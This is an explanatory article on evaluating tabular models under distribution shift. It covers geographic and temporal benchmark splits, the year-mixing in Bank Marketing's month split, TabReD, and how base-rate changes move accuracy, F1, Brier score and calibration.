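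Kim and colleagues' method, DR-TFM, retrains 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters to reduce errors on groups the original model handles badly. It estimates these groups, or mixtures of them, from the training data. The better of its two versions raised average worst-group accuracy across the three transfers from 64.2% to 71.9%, and raised mean group accuracy by one point. The table shows the worst-group scores for that version.

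| Training state | Test state | TabPFN | With DR-TFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.9% | 69.3% |
| Arizona | Massachusetts | 61.6% | 73.8% |
| Michigan | Michigan | 63.5% | 71.4% |
| Michigan | Arizona | 59.1% | 71.4% |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 77.0% | 72.8% |
| Massachusetts | Michigan | 71.9% | 70.5% |

Models trained in Arizona or Michigan improved whether they were tested in the same state or a different one, while models trained in Massachusetts got worse in both cases. The method therefore seems mostly to correct an imbalance that comes from the training state, perhaps a tendency to miss high earners. That is useful, but weak evidence that the method helps a model perform in a new place. The results also cover only three of the 2,550 possible transfers.

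### Is the splitting attribute really geographic?

Adult's "native-country" column records where people were born, not where they live. Ding and colleagues traced the data to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households, and matched this column to the survey's birthplace variable. Everyone in Singh and colleagues' shift partition therefore lived in the United States, worked in the same national economy and was labelled using the same $50,000 income threshold. The split tests whether a model fitted to people born in the US also works for immigrants. This is a reasonable question for an American employer or lender, but the result would be little help to someone planning to use the model in another country.

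The birthplace column also has gaps. To match every row, Ding and colleagues had to treat people born in Russia or Guyana as having an unknown birthplace. Singh and colleagues dropped all records with missing values, so they probably removed these immigrants from a partition meant to contain everyone born abroad.

Mexico's urban flag separates households by type of settlement, not by region. A village falls in the same partition as a village at the other end of the country, but in a different one from the nearest city, which may be only a few kilometres away. The split suits a social programme that began in cities and is expanding to the countryside. To test whether a model trained on households in northern Mexico works in the south, a researcher would have to split by state and keep urban and rural households in both parts.

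Country is a truly geographic attribute in the African data, where the shift partition contains people in Uganda. However, Singh and colleagues do not give the survey year for each country. If the years differ, the split changes both place and time, and some of the difference in account ownership could come from the spread of banking between surveys. Counting records by country and year would show whether they differ. If each country has only one survey year, no analysis of this table alone can fully separate the two effects, although a researcher could at least compare any two countries that share a year. Even then, the four countries allow only four possible hold-outs, and Uganda is one of them.

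### Problems with columns and weights

Keeping the splitting column as a feature can cause trouble even if the column, unlike Mexico's urban flag, varies within the training partition. Singh and colleagues used one-hot encoding, which replaces a country column with a yes-or-no column for each country. If they kept country as a feature and built the encoding from the training partition alone, every Ugandan would have "no" for Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania, a combination that no training record has. Some software stops with an error when the data contain a new category. A common variant is riskier because it would give Ugandans the same encoding as Kenyans. It drops one column, here Kenya's, as redundant, since anyone in the training data who is not in Rwanda or Tanzania must be in Kenya.

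Adding a column for Uganda does not solve the problem, because it contains only "no" during training. In a logistic regression, the country columns adjust for differences in account ownership that the other features do not explain. For a country outside the training data, the model applies an adjustment that was not fitted to that country, so it can easily predict too many or too few accounts. Removing the country columns makes the test clearer, because the model can then use only features that have the same possible values everywhere.

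Some codes mean something different in the new place. Ding and colleagues' commuting task includes codes for local areas of at least 100,000 people. These codes are unique only within a state, so an area in Texas can have the same code as one in California. A model trained only on California could apply commuting patterns from the Californian area to the unrelated Texan one. The task's state column does not prevent this, because it has the same value in every training row.

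Other columns can still indicate place after the researcher removes the splitting attribute. The income task has no state column, but it includes place of birth, which distinguishes individual US states. Many people live where they were born, so a model trained on several states can partly infer where someone lives. The meaning of a birthplace also depends on the test state. A person born in Massachusetts is a local there, but in Arizona is someone who has moved across the country, perhaps for a better job. Citizenship status can have a similar effect, and Mougan and colleagues found that it contributed most to the change in their model's behaviour in Puerto Rico. Dropping such columns reduces the problem but also removes any useful information they contain.

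Survey weights affect the base rate. A weight indicates roughly how many people each respondent represents. Ding and colleagues warn that users need the weights to make their sample represent the US population, but *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) notes that their software ignores the weights. The state base rates above also appear to be shares of records, not of residents. Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents earn more than $50,000, and each of them represents 90 people while each of the others represents 110. The unweighted base rate is 40%, but the weighted rate is about 35%. If the weights follow a different pattern in another state, ignoring them can enlarge, shrink or reverse the apparent base-rate shift between the two states.

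Weights also matter when a researcher combines states. For their national accuracy figures, Ding and colleagues used at most 100,000 records from any state, which cuts California's contribution roughly in half. The majority-class predictor's 63.1% accuracy therefore comes from a sample that underrepresents the largest states. In Adult, the weight is an ordinary column called "fnlwgt". A researcher who uses every column as a feature will train the model partly on a number that the Census Bureau calculated to balance its survey and that doesn't describe the person's work or skills.

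## Does a split by contact month or year measure change over time?

Researchers split a table by time to imitate using a model after the period its training data came from. Whether the split does this depends on the splitting attribute. A full date puts records in chronological order, and a year of entry does the same for groups of people. A calendar month does neither if the table covers more than one year, because records from the same month can come from different years.

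### Three ways to divide records by time

In a cut-off design, the researcher chooses a date, fits the model on earlier records and tests it on later ones. For example, the fertility study described earlier fitted models on treatment cycles from 2019–2022 and tested them on later cycles. The outcomes of some earlier records may not be known by the cut-off date. A lender fitting a model on that date could not yet know that a loan issued a month earlier would default a year later. A single cut-off also gives only one comparison, and a recession just after it could dominate the result. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates shows whether the result is typical.

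A cohort design compares people who entered the data at different times. The medical-spending table comes from a US survey that starts a new cohort each year and interviews its members five times over two calendar years. The task is to predict from someone's first-year information whether they will have high medical spending in their second year. Singh and colleagues trained on the cohort that began in 2014 and tested on the one that began in 2015. This split respects the order of time, because the first cohort's second-year spending and the second cohort's first-year information were both complete by the end of 2015. Apart from delays in publishing the data, someone could have built the model then and used it to predict the second cohort's spending in 2016.

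But the cohorts are only a year apart, so the test covers little change. With simple random samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one-point rise in the base rate about one time in 40. Singh and colleagues do not give the threshold for high spending. If it is the same dollar amount in both years, rising medical prices could explain part of the increase.

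A split by calendar month divides records by their position in the year. It could suit a shop that has sales data for spring and summer and wants to know whether its model will work at Christmas. But if the table covers several years, both partitions contain early and late records, so the model can train on events that happened after the ones it is tested on. This problem affects Bank Marketing, which Singh and colleagues split by calendar month.

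### What the held-out months contain

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page describes a file of 41,188 records from a Portuguese bank's phone campaigns, in date order from May 2008 to November 2010. The file gives the month of the last call to each customer, but not the year. Singh and colleagues held out September to December. They describe the training partition as covering the other eight months, but the file has no calls from January or February, so the partition covers six.

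The table covers the full file, including the incomplete records that Singh and colleagues dropped.

| Month | Calls | Subscribers | Subscription rate | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 546 | 276 | 50.5% | Training |
| April | 2,632 | 539 | 20.5% | Training |
| May | 13,769 | 886 | 6.4% | Training |
| June | 5,318 | 559 | 10.5% | Training |
| July | 7,174 | 649 | 9.0% | Training |
| August | 6,178 | 655 | 10.6% | Training |
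| September | 570 | 256 | 44.9% | Shift |
| October | 718 | 315 | 43.9% | Shift |
| November | 4,101 | 416 | 10.1% | Shift |
| December | 182 | 89 | 48.9% | Shift |

November accounts for 74% of the calls in the shift partition, and its subscription rate is almost the same as the training months' combined rate of 10.0%. If Singh and colleagues had held out November alone, there would have been almost no base-rate shift. September, October and December account for 26% of the held-out calls but 61% of the subscribers. The held-out rate of nearly 20% therefore averages November's rate with much higher rates from the other three months, and no single month has a rate close to it.

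A model could do equally well in November and in the training months, lose accuracy only in the three small months, and still have a sizeable accuracy gap. Separate scores for each month would show this. The training partition also contains an exceptional month, March, which has the highest rate of all.

*Bank Marketing Campaign Analysis* (2026) notes that subscription rates are lowest in the busiest months, May to August, and suggests that intensive campaigns are less effective. That may be part of the explanation, but there is a simpler one that the month column doesn't show.

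### Which calls came first?

The row order shows the year of each call, because the file is in date order and a new year begins wherever the months jump back from the end of the year to the spring. Using this method after removing 12 duplicate records, Jia, Li and colleagues counted 27,682 calls in 2008, 11,436 in 2009 and 2,058 in 2010 in *Data Analytics Project on Bank Marketing Data Set*. The file also records the consumer price index for each month, which helps to date the calls. The next table keeps the duplicates and separates the calls by year and partition.

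| Year | March to August (training) | September to December (shift) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23,997 calls, 4.6% subscribed | 3,693 calls, 6.3% subscribed |
| 2009–2010 | 11,620 calls, 21.2% subscribed | 1,878 calls, 44.9% subscribed |

About two thirds of the calls in each partition come from 2008, so the split does not compare an earlier period with a later one. A third of the calls in the training months took place in 2009 or 2010, after two thirds of the held-out calls, and would not have been available to a bank building a model for autumn 2008.

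The years also help explain why November looks ordinary. About 88% of the November calls date from 2008, when few people subscribed in any month, whereas about 95% of the calls in September, October and December date from 2009 or 2010. From May to August, 74% of the calls date from 2008, so the low rates in those busy months may reflect the year more than the intensity of the campaign.

The season might still matter, since the two partitions' subscription rates differ by 24 percentage points within 2009–2010. But Jia and colleagues' plot shows the subscription rate rising steadily from July 2009, so part of that difference probably arises because the autumn calls came later. Separating season from trend would require comparing the same months over several years, and the file covers less than three.

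If the data were split at the end of 2008 instead, the base rate would be 4.8% in the training partition and 24.5% in the shift partition. The majority-class predictor would lose almost 20 points of accuracy, compared with 8.5 in the split by month. The split by month therefore greatly understates how much the subscription rate changed over the period.

The cause of that change is less clear. Jia and colleagues link it to the financial crisis that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. They suggest that customers responded to the new economic conditions, in which interest rates had fallen. But the bank in the dataset also made far fewer calls, about 2,000 in 2010 compared with about 27,700 in the last eight months of 2008. If it had become more selective about whom to call, the subscription rate could have risen without any change in how a given customer would respond.

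Training on later calls can also make the test too easy. The file includes five economic indicators, such as a daily interest rate and a quarterly employment figure. Economic conditions in August 2009 were close to those in September 2009, so a model trained on the August calls can learn how customers responded under similar conditions. Removing the month column would not prevent this, because the indicators also show roughly when a call took place.

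The column recording the length of the last call would also be a problem in any of the three designs. The bank cannot know this length before calling, and by the time the call ends, it also knows whether the customer subscribed. Keeping the column would give the model information from the future even if the records were in chronological order. Jia and colleagues recommend discarding it for realistic predictions.

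### The effect of dropping incomplete records

Singh and colleagues dropped 10,700 records with missing values, which raised the overall base rate because only about 7% of those customers had subscribed. The notebook *Bank Marketing* counts 4,640 subscribers in the full file, or 11.3% of customers. Among the 30,488 records that Singh and colleagues kept, the rate is 12.7%.

They also dropped far more records from one partition than from the other.

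| | Training months | Held-out months |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the full file | 35,617 | 5,571 |
| Share dropped | 28% | 14% |
| Subscription rate before dropping | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Subscription rate after dropping | 11.3% | 19.8% |

Dropping the records reduced the difference in base rate from 9.3 points to 8.5, a modest effect that comes entirely from how the researchers prepared the data. Dropping them also means the published scores describe only customers with complete records, though the bank would presumably want to call the others too.

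Most of the loss comes from one column, which shows whether the customer has credit in default. It is missing for 8,597 customers, "no" for 32,588 and "yes" for only three, so the known values give a model almost no information. Removing the column would have kept at least 6,500 of the dropped records. Jia and colleagues instead treated "unknown" as a separate category, reasoning that a missing answer to such a sensitive question might be informative.

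### A second split of the same calls

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a different split of Bank Marketing, with calls from May to August 2008 in the training partition and calls from October and November 2008 in the shift partition. This is a cut-off design with a month's gap, and the two periods fall on either side of the Lehman collapse. It tests whether a model built just before the crisis would have worked just after it, which is a much clearer question than the one the split by calendar month addresses.

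In the full file, 4.6% of customers subscribed in the first period and 6.3% in the second. The majority-class predictor would therefore have an accuracy of 95.4% in the first period and 93.7% in the second, a fall of only 1.7 points. By November 2008, either most customers had not yet changed their behaviour or the bank had not yet changed whom it called.

The published accuracies do not fit these rates. Nguyen and colleagues report that TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, scored 90.2% on the training period and 85.9% on the later one. If these rates were right, TabPFN would be five points less accurate than always predicting "no" even on data from the training period, which is hard to believe for such a strong model.

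The scores fit much better if the split used the same months from all three years. Under that split, 8.5% of customers subscribed in May to August and 15.2% in October and November, so the majority-class predictor scores 91.5% and 84.8%.

| Split | Base rate, training | Base rate, shift | Majority-class accuracy, training | Majority-class accuracy, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 only | 4.6% | 6.3% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
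| Same months, all years | 8.5% | 15.2% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| TabPFN's reported accuracy | | | 90.2% | 85.9% |

Each TabPFN score comes from 1,280 test records, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Selecting months by name would combine the years, because the file has no year column, but this explanation is only an inference. The version of the data is also uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues list both account balance and economic indicators among the features, while the repository's older file lacks the economic indicators and the newer file lacks account balance.

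If the years were combined, the changed base rate could account for the whole fall in accuracy, because TabPFN lost about four points and the majority-class predictor would lose almost seven. We could then learn little from the result about the effect of the crisis.

Nguyen and colleagues classify the Bank Marketing shift as benign because the fall is below their threshold of 4.8 points. They also tested a monitor meant to raise an alarm only when a shift damages accuracy, and it raised a false alarm on at least 98% of batches from this shift partition. One reason may be the economic indicators, which make the two periods easy to tell apart even if the model remains about as accurate.

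### Do the best models change when the test data come later?

Many tabular datasets lack the timestamps needed to split them at a cut-off date. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) examined 100 datasets used to compare models for tabular data. After setting aside those with other problems, they found 53 that might have changed over time, but only 15 of these had timestamps. Even in Gardner and colleagues' distribution-shift benchmark, only eight of the 15 datasets could be split by time.

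Rubachev and colleagues therefore assembled TabReD, a benchmark of eight large datasets with dates. Four come from Kaggle competitions and cover insurance sales, discount offers, loan defaults and Moscow house prices. The other four come from systems in use at a large technology company and cover cooking times, grocery deliveries, car journeys and the weather. The researchers fitted models on each dataset's earliest records, chose settings using later ones and tested on the latest.

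They then shuffled the records and repeated the comparison with partitions of the same sizes. The table shows the average percentage improvement over a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

| Model | Split by time | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Several MLPs with a richer encoding of numbers | +1.28 | +0.96 |
| XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting | +0.91 | +2.02 |
| Several MLPs | +0.67 | +0.28 |
| One MLP with a richer encoding of numbers | +0.61 | +0.47 |
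| MLP trained longer, with altered copies of the data | −1.98 | −0.47 |
| TabR, which looks up similar training records | −2.78 | +0.60 |

XGBoost has a clear lead with random splits but falls to second with splits by time, while TabR drops from third to last. A researcher who used random splits might therefore choose the wrong model for future data.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost benefits from clues about time that a random split leaks into the test. TabR could benefit similarly. A random split of weather records may leave the training partition with a reading taken near the test record in both place and time, and TabR can predict well by looking it up. No such reading exists when all the test data come later than the training data. Most of TabR's improvement under random splitting does come from the weather dataset, so its average improvement is a weaker guide to the other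 seven datasets.

TabR's poor result is only partly due to time. With the same split by time but only the 20 most important features, TabR beat the MLP by 1.09%. The full datasets have between 103 and 986 features, and irrelevant ones can make it harder to find truly similar records. However, the MLP did 5.65% worse with 20 features, so TabR was compared with a weaker baseline.

Both the fitted model and the test records change in this comparison, so the difference in scores is not an accuracy gap. Later records may be harder to predict, even for a model trained on them. This would affect the absolute scores more than the rankings, so the rankings are more useful.

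Base rates matter less in TabReD than in Bank Marketing. Five of its eight tasks involve predicting a quantity, so they have no base rate. For the other three, Rubachev and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative. Changing only the proportion of positives does not affect AUC. The outcomes still changed over time. They measured the Wasserstein distance between training and test outcomes and found that it was larger when they split by time. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, this distance is the size of the base-rate shift.

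They also plotted ordinary error rates over time, which can be misleading when base rates change. Errors rose on the insurance and house-price data but fell on the loan data during 2020. The researchers suggest that outcomes may have become less noisy. A falling default rate would also reduce the errors of a model that seldom predicts default. Plotting the default rate alongside the errors would help to distinguish the two explanations.

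### Methods designed for gradual change

Rubachev and colleagues tested two existing methods for handling distribution shift. Deep CORAL trains a neural network to represent data from different periods in similar ways, and Deep Feature Reweighting adjusts a trained network using the most recent training records. Neither improved on the ordinary MLP overall. On house prices, Deep CORAL increased the typical error from 0.251 to 0.265.

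Later work on TabReD found that results also depend on the choice of validation data, the records used to choose a model's settings. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, observed that reserving the latest pre-test records for validation leaves a time gap between the training and test records. Drawing the validation records at random from the whole pre-test period improved results because the model could also learn from recent records. This does not leak future data, since every test record still comes later. Giving models a representation of time that captures trends and repeating cycles improved results further.

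Gradual change over time is still a problem for large pretrained models. In *On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Rubachev, Kotelnikov and colleagues found that, after further training, a newer version of TabPFN did best on standard datasets with random splits. On datasets with gradual change and many features, it was less stable, and older methods still did better.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier attempt to build change over time into pretraining. It learns from artificial tables whose rules change gradually, whereas ordinary TabPFN learns from artificial tables in which the training and test records follow the same rules. A simulated network of causes and effects generates each table, and a second network controls how the first one changes. The model can then learn to recognise a trend in the training records and continue it into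 the test period. Across 18 artificial and real datasets, its average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative.

Nguyen and colleagues later found no such advantage. Across 15 comparisons, Drift-Resilient TabPFN was on average 1.4 points less accurate on the shift partition than ordinary TabPFN. But most of their splits don't involve gradual change, since they divide patients by hospital, for example, or forests by elevation. Bank Marketing is the only dataset divided by date, and both models scored 85.9% on its shift partition. That split may combine several years, so it is a poor test of whether a model can follow a trend. The results suggest that a method designed for gradual change can reduce accuracy under other kinds of shift, as accuracy fell by eight points when the models moved from photographs to drawings and paintings.

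### How often does an older model become out of date?

Most of these studies cover a few datasets, which the researchers chose partly because they expected change. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) looks for change much more widely. It considers 242 health outcomes in insurance records from 2015 to 2020, and testing them at different times gives 1,010 prediction tasks.

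A fall in the older model's score was not enough for a task to count as shifted. The older model also had to be no longer the best available for the later period. Checking this requires a reference model trained on data from that period. If the outcome has become harder to predict, the reference model will also score badly, and the older model need not be out of date.

By this standard, 9.7% of the tasks showed a shift across the whole population, while 93.0% showed one in at least one subgroup. The difference is plausible, because a new treatment or a change in how doctors record a diagnosis may affect only certain patients, and an overall average can hide the effect on them. The second figure counts every task in which an algorithm searching for affected subgroups found at least one, so the two figures are not competing estimates of how often models fail. For most tasks, last year's model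 was still good enough on average, but a hospital that checked only the average could miss the patients for whom it was not.

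## How far can a changed base rate move a score when the model has not got worse?

A changed base rate affects accuracy most for the majority-class predictor, which gets every example of one class right and every example of the other wrong. The effect on most real models is smaller, and we can calculate it for any model using only its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) and the change in base rate.

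### Accuracy as an average of two rates

Suppose a test set has n records and a base rate of π. It contains πn positives, and the model classifies TPR·πn of them correctly. It also contains (1 − π)n negatives, and the model classifies TNR·(1 − π)n of those correctly. Adding the correct predictions and dividing by n gives

accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·TNR.

If the base rate moves from π to π′ while both rates stay the same, then

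change in accuracy = (π′ − π)·(TPR − TNR).

If a model's accuracy within each class stays the same, its overall accuracy cannot change by more than the base rate does, and it does not change at all if the model is equally accurate on both classes. For example, a model that correctly identified 65% of high earners and 90% of low earners in every state would be about five percentage points less accurate in Connecticut, where 49.5% of people in the survey data earn more than $50,000, than in Arkansas, where 28.2% do.

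When the outcome is rare, TPR is usually lower than TNR, so a higher base rate lowers accuracy. A model fitted to make few errors predicts a positive only when its estimated probability is above 50%. In the training months of Bank Marketing, the odds that a customer subscribes are about 1 to 8, so a customer's features have to raise the odds roughly eightfold before the model predicts a subscription. Many subscribers' features don't raise the odds that much, so the model misses them. For mortgages, the positive outcome is common, so a higher base rate normally raises accuracy.

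Whether the score rises or falls also depends on the threshold, the predicted probability above which the model predicts a positive. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, applied several thresholds to one set of artificial predictions. At 50%, the model correctly classified 82.0% of positives and 94.0% of negatives. At 28%, it correctly classified 95.0% and 80.7%. If the base rate rose by 8.5 points, accuracy would fall by 1.0 point at the 50% threshold and rise by 1.2 points at 28%.

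A favourable change in the base rate can hide a decline in a model's ability to recognise one class. In the Adult split, the share of high earners falls from 25.3% in the ID data to 19.3% among people born abroad, who make up the OOD data. A model that recognised 60% of high earners and 93% of low earners would have an ID accuracy of 84.7%. If it recognised only 50% of high earners in the OOD data, and still 93% of low earners, its accuracy there would also be 84.7%.

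If a paper reports accuracy, TPR and TNR for one test set, the identity also gives π = (accuracy − TNR)/(TPR − TNR). Baygin and colleagues use invented scores to show how a reader could check reported results this way, since accuracy must lie between TPR and TNR. The check is of little use when TPR and TNR are close, because small rounding errors then produce large errors in π.

### A worked example with the bank's calls

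In Singh and colleagues' split of Bank Marketing, the base rate rises from 11.33% to 19.79%. They give no separate error rates for subscribers and other customers, so suppose that a model correctly classifies 40% of subscribers and 97% of the others in both partitions.

| Measure | Training months | Held-out months |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| Precision: share of predicted subscribers who subscribe | 63.0% | 76.7% |
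| Negative predictive value: share of predicted non-subscribers who don't subscribe | 92.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 score: harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 48.9% | 52.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, usual formula: mean of TPR and TNR | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Mean of precision and negative predictive value | 77.8% | 81.7% |

Accuracy falls by 4.8 points, although the model's error rates have not changed for either class. With these assumed rates, the change in base rate would account for roughly a third to a half of the falls of 10 to 15 points that the study mentions. Precision, and therefore F1, rises because the held-out months have more subscribers for the model to find and fewer other customers for it to flag by mistake. The model would therefore appear to have got worse if judged by accuracy and better if judged by F1.

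The effect on precision is much larger when outcomes are rarer. Baygin and colleagues fixed the true positive rate at 80% and the true negative rate at 90%, then lowered the base rate from 50% to 0.1%. Precision fell from 88.9% to 0.8% and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016, while accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between predicted and actual outcomes that some researchers prefer for imbalanced data, fell from 0.704 to 0.074. Eleven of the 22 measures they examined changed with the base rate.

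### Two formulas for balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, which should make it a good measure for splits like these. But under this name Singh and colleagues print a different formula, the mean of precision and negative predictive value (last row of the table). For the model in the example, the usual formula gives 68.5% in both partitions, while the printed one rises from 77.8% to 81.7%. The printed formula is also undefined for the majority-class predictor in this split, because precision is undefined when a model never predicts a subscription.

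The formula may be a misprint. Gradient boosting has poor balanced accuracy, which fits the usual formula if the model seldom predicts the rare outcome. Under the printed formula, such a model's high precision would tend to raise its score. This is weak evidence of a misprint, and only the code behind the plots could show which formula the researchers used. Until someone checks it, a change in their balanced accuracy between partitions could come entirely from the base rate.

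### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

Most classifiers estimate a probability and then turn it into a yes or no. Suppose the bank's model gives a probability of 63.0% to every customer it flags as a likely subscriber and 7.3% to everyone else. These probabilities match the share of each group that subscribed in the training months, so the model is calibrated for those months.

In the held-out months, 76.7% of flagged customers and 13.2% of the rest subscribe. The model's probabilities are now too low for both groups. Its average predicted probability of subscribing is 13.1%, but 19.8% of customers subscribe. Even the best possible classifier for the original population needs a correction after label shift, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) demonstrates with simulated data.

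If the shift is pure label shift and the new base rate is known, the correction is simple. For a customer with an original probability p, the new probability is

p′ = p·(π′/π) / [p·(π′/π) + (1 − p)·(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

For a flagged customer, p is 0.630. The share of subscribers is 0.1979/0.1133 = 1.747 times what it was, and the share of other customers is 0.8021/0.8867 = 0.905 times what it was. The numerator is 0.630 × 1.747 = 1.101, and the other term in the denominator is 0.370 × 0.905 = 0.335. The corrected probability is therefore 1.101/(1.101 + 0.335), or 76.7%, which is exactly the share of flagged customers who subscribe in the held-out months.

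*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the formula by writing Bayes' theorem once for each population. P(x|y) is assumed to be the same in both, so it cancels, leaving each class's old probability multiplied by the ratio of its new share to its old one. Dividing these products by their total makes them add up to one. The appendix misstates the assumption as P(y|x) being the same in both populations. If that were true, the old probabilities would still be right and would need no correction.

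The correction can also change decisions. It multiplies every customer's odds of subscribing by 1.93, so an original probability of 34% becomes 50%. A more detailed model would therefore start to predict a subscription for customers whose original probabilities were between 34% and 50%. The two-probability model's decisions stay the same, because neither group's probability crosses 50%.

### What happens to measures based on probabilities

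The next table gives the two-probability model's scores before and after the correction. ROC area is another name for AUC, the measure of ranking used in TabReD. Average precision is a common way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR as the threshold changes. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower values are better for both the Brier score and log loss.

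| Measure | Training months | Held-out months, original probabilities | Held-out months, corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Average precision | 0.320 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.121 |
| Log loss | 0.291 | 0.430 | 0.407 |
| Average prediction minus actual rate | 0 | −6.7 points | 0 |

Only ROC area is the same in all three columns. It compares the scores of positives with those of negatives, and label shift changes how common each class is but not the distribution of scores within it. Average precision rises with the base rate, as precision does. The correction affects neither ROC area nor average precision, because it raises every probability without changing the order of the customers.

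The Brier score and log loss depend on the base rate in the same way as accuracy. With the original probabilities, the model's average squared error is 0.57 for subscribers and 0.02 for everyone else, so the Brier score gets worse whenever the share of subscribers rises. Correcting the probabilities for the new base rate removes only about a tenth of the increase. The rest arises because subscriptions are harder to predict when the base rate is closer to 50%. Predicting the correct base rate for every customer would give a Brier score of 0.100 in the training months and 0.159 in the held-out months. The corrected model's score is 21% lower than this baseline in the training months and 23% lower in the held-out months, so its relative advantage has not shrunk.

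A benchmark user can calculate the new base rate from the outcomes in the shift partition. Someone using the model in practice would have to estimate it, for example with the method Lipton and colleagues proposed for the pneumonia problem. The corrected scores therefore describe a model whose user knows the new base rate, information the original model was not given.

### Why none of this is guaranteed under other shifts

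TPR, TNR and ROC area stay fixed only if the positives and the negatives in the shift partition each resemble those in training. Covariate shift can change all three even if P(y|x) stays the same. In the ten-loan example, replacing a low-income default with a high-income repayment raised the income rule's TPR from 50% to 67%, because a larger share of the southern repayers then had high incomes. If a region had only low-income borrowers, a model that ranked people by income could not rank them, and its ROC area would drop to 0.5. Accuracy, F1, average precision, the Brier score and log loss can change too, because the new mix may contain more cases that are hard to predict.

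Calibration is a partial exception. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift if every kind of person in the new population was also present in training. But the proof requires the predicted probability to be right for every combination of features, which is a much stronger condition than the usual calibration check tests. A model that gave every bank customer 11.33% would pass that check in the training months but fail it once the mix of customers changed enough to move the base rate.

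Correcting for label shift would also do harm here, because if P(y|x) had stayed the same and the model's 63.0% was already right, the formula would wrongly change it to 76.7%. Conditional shift can change any measure, because the same features now go with different outcomes. The errors could cancel out in one measure and still show up in another.

Van Amsterdam suggests using cause and effect to guess which measures will stay stable when a model moves to another clinic. A disease causes symptoms, so moving a diagnostic model may produce label shift, and its ROC area should stay stable while its calibration changes. For a prognostic model, which predicts a later outcome from a patient's present state, he expects calibration to stay stable while ROC area changes. He tested this on 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models and found that changes in ROC area varied about eight times as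 much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data had no comparable calibration figures. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that TPR and TNR vary with the base rate, so even diagnosis rarely involves pure label shift.

Most datasets in this field are closer to prognosis. For example, income and past borrowing affect whether someone repays, so if only the mix of borrowers changes, we should expect calibration to hold better than ROC area. A stable ROC area is still useful evidence when the base rate changes across such a split, because it shows that the model ranks cases as well as before, even if its accuracy has changed.

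### Comparing models when the threshold is fixed

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no predictions at two of them, ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. Flores and colleagues argue that both should be used more, because people often choose a model before they know what threshold they will need. The Brier score averages the cost of errors over all possible thresholds. But their analysis assumes a constant base rate, so it does not justify comparing Brier scores between partitions with different base rates.

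Comparing two models on the same shift partition is safer because the base rate is the same for both, but a fixed threshold can still mislead. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, trained models to predict diabetes in women aged 29 or under and tested them on older women, which raised the base rate from 21.2% to 49.5%. They compared ordinary logistic regression with versions whose coefficients they pulled towards values suggested by large language models. At a threshold of 50%, one of these versions improved F1 by 0.089, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

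The researchers then chose a threshold for each model using only the training population, and the improvement disappeared. The threshold was 25% for every model. This change raised the F1 of ordinary logistic regression by 0.166 to 0.724, compared with 0.647 for the supposedly better model at 50%. That model had scored higher mainly because it predicted diabetes more readily.

Langseth and colleagues blame the changed base rate, but that is probably only part of the explanation. They chose the 25% threshold without seeing any older women, so 50% was already a poor threshold for F1 among younger women. The higher base rate increased the loss in F1 from using 50%. They recommend reporting the Brier score or log loss. If a study does use F1, they recommend choosing a threshold for every model, including the baseline.

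Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, criticise F1 more strongly. They assessed 32 measures on two criteria. The correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and the measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. Only F1 failed both. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) takes another approach and treats the future base rate as unknown. It defines its evaluation over a range of possible populations, with a separate term for how serious one kind of error is relative to the other.

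### ROC area or precision-recall area?

Researchers disagree about how to measure ranking when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can make a model look more reliable than it is, because readers misinterpret the true negative rate. If one record in a thousand is positive, a model that wrongly flags 1% of negatives raises about ten false alarms for every real positive. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) illustrates the concern with a simulated model with an ROC area of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32.

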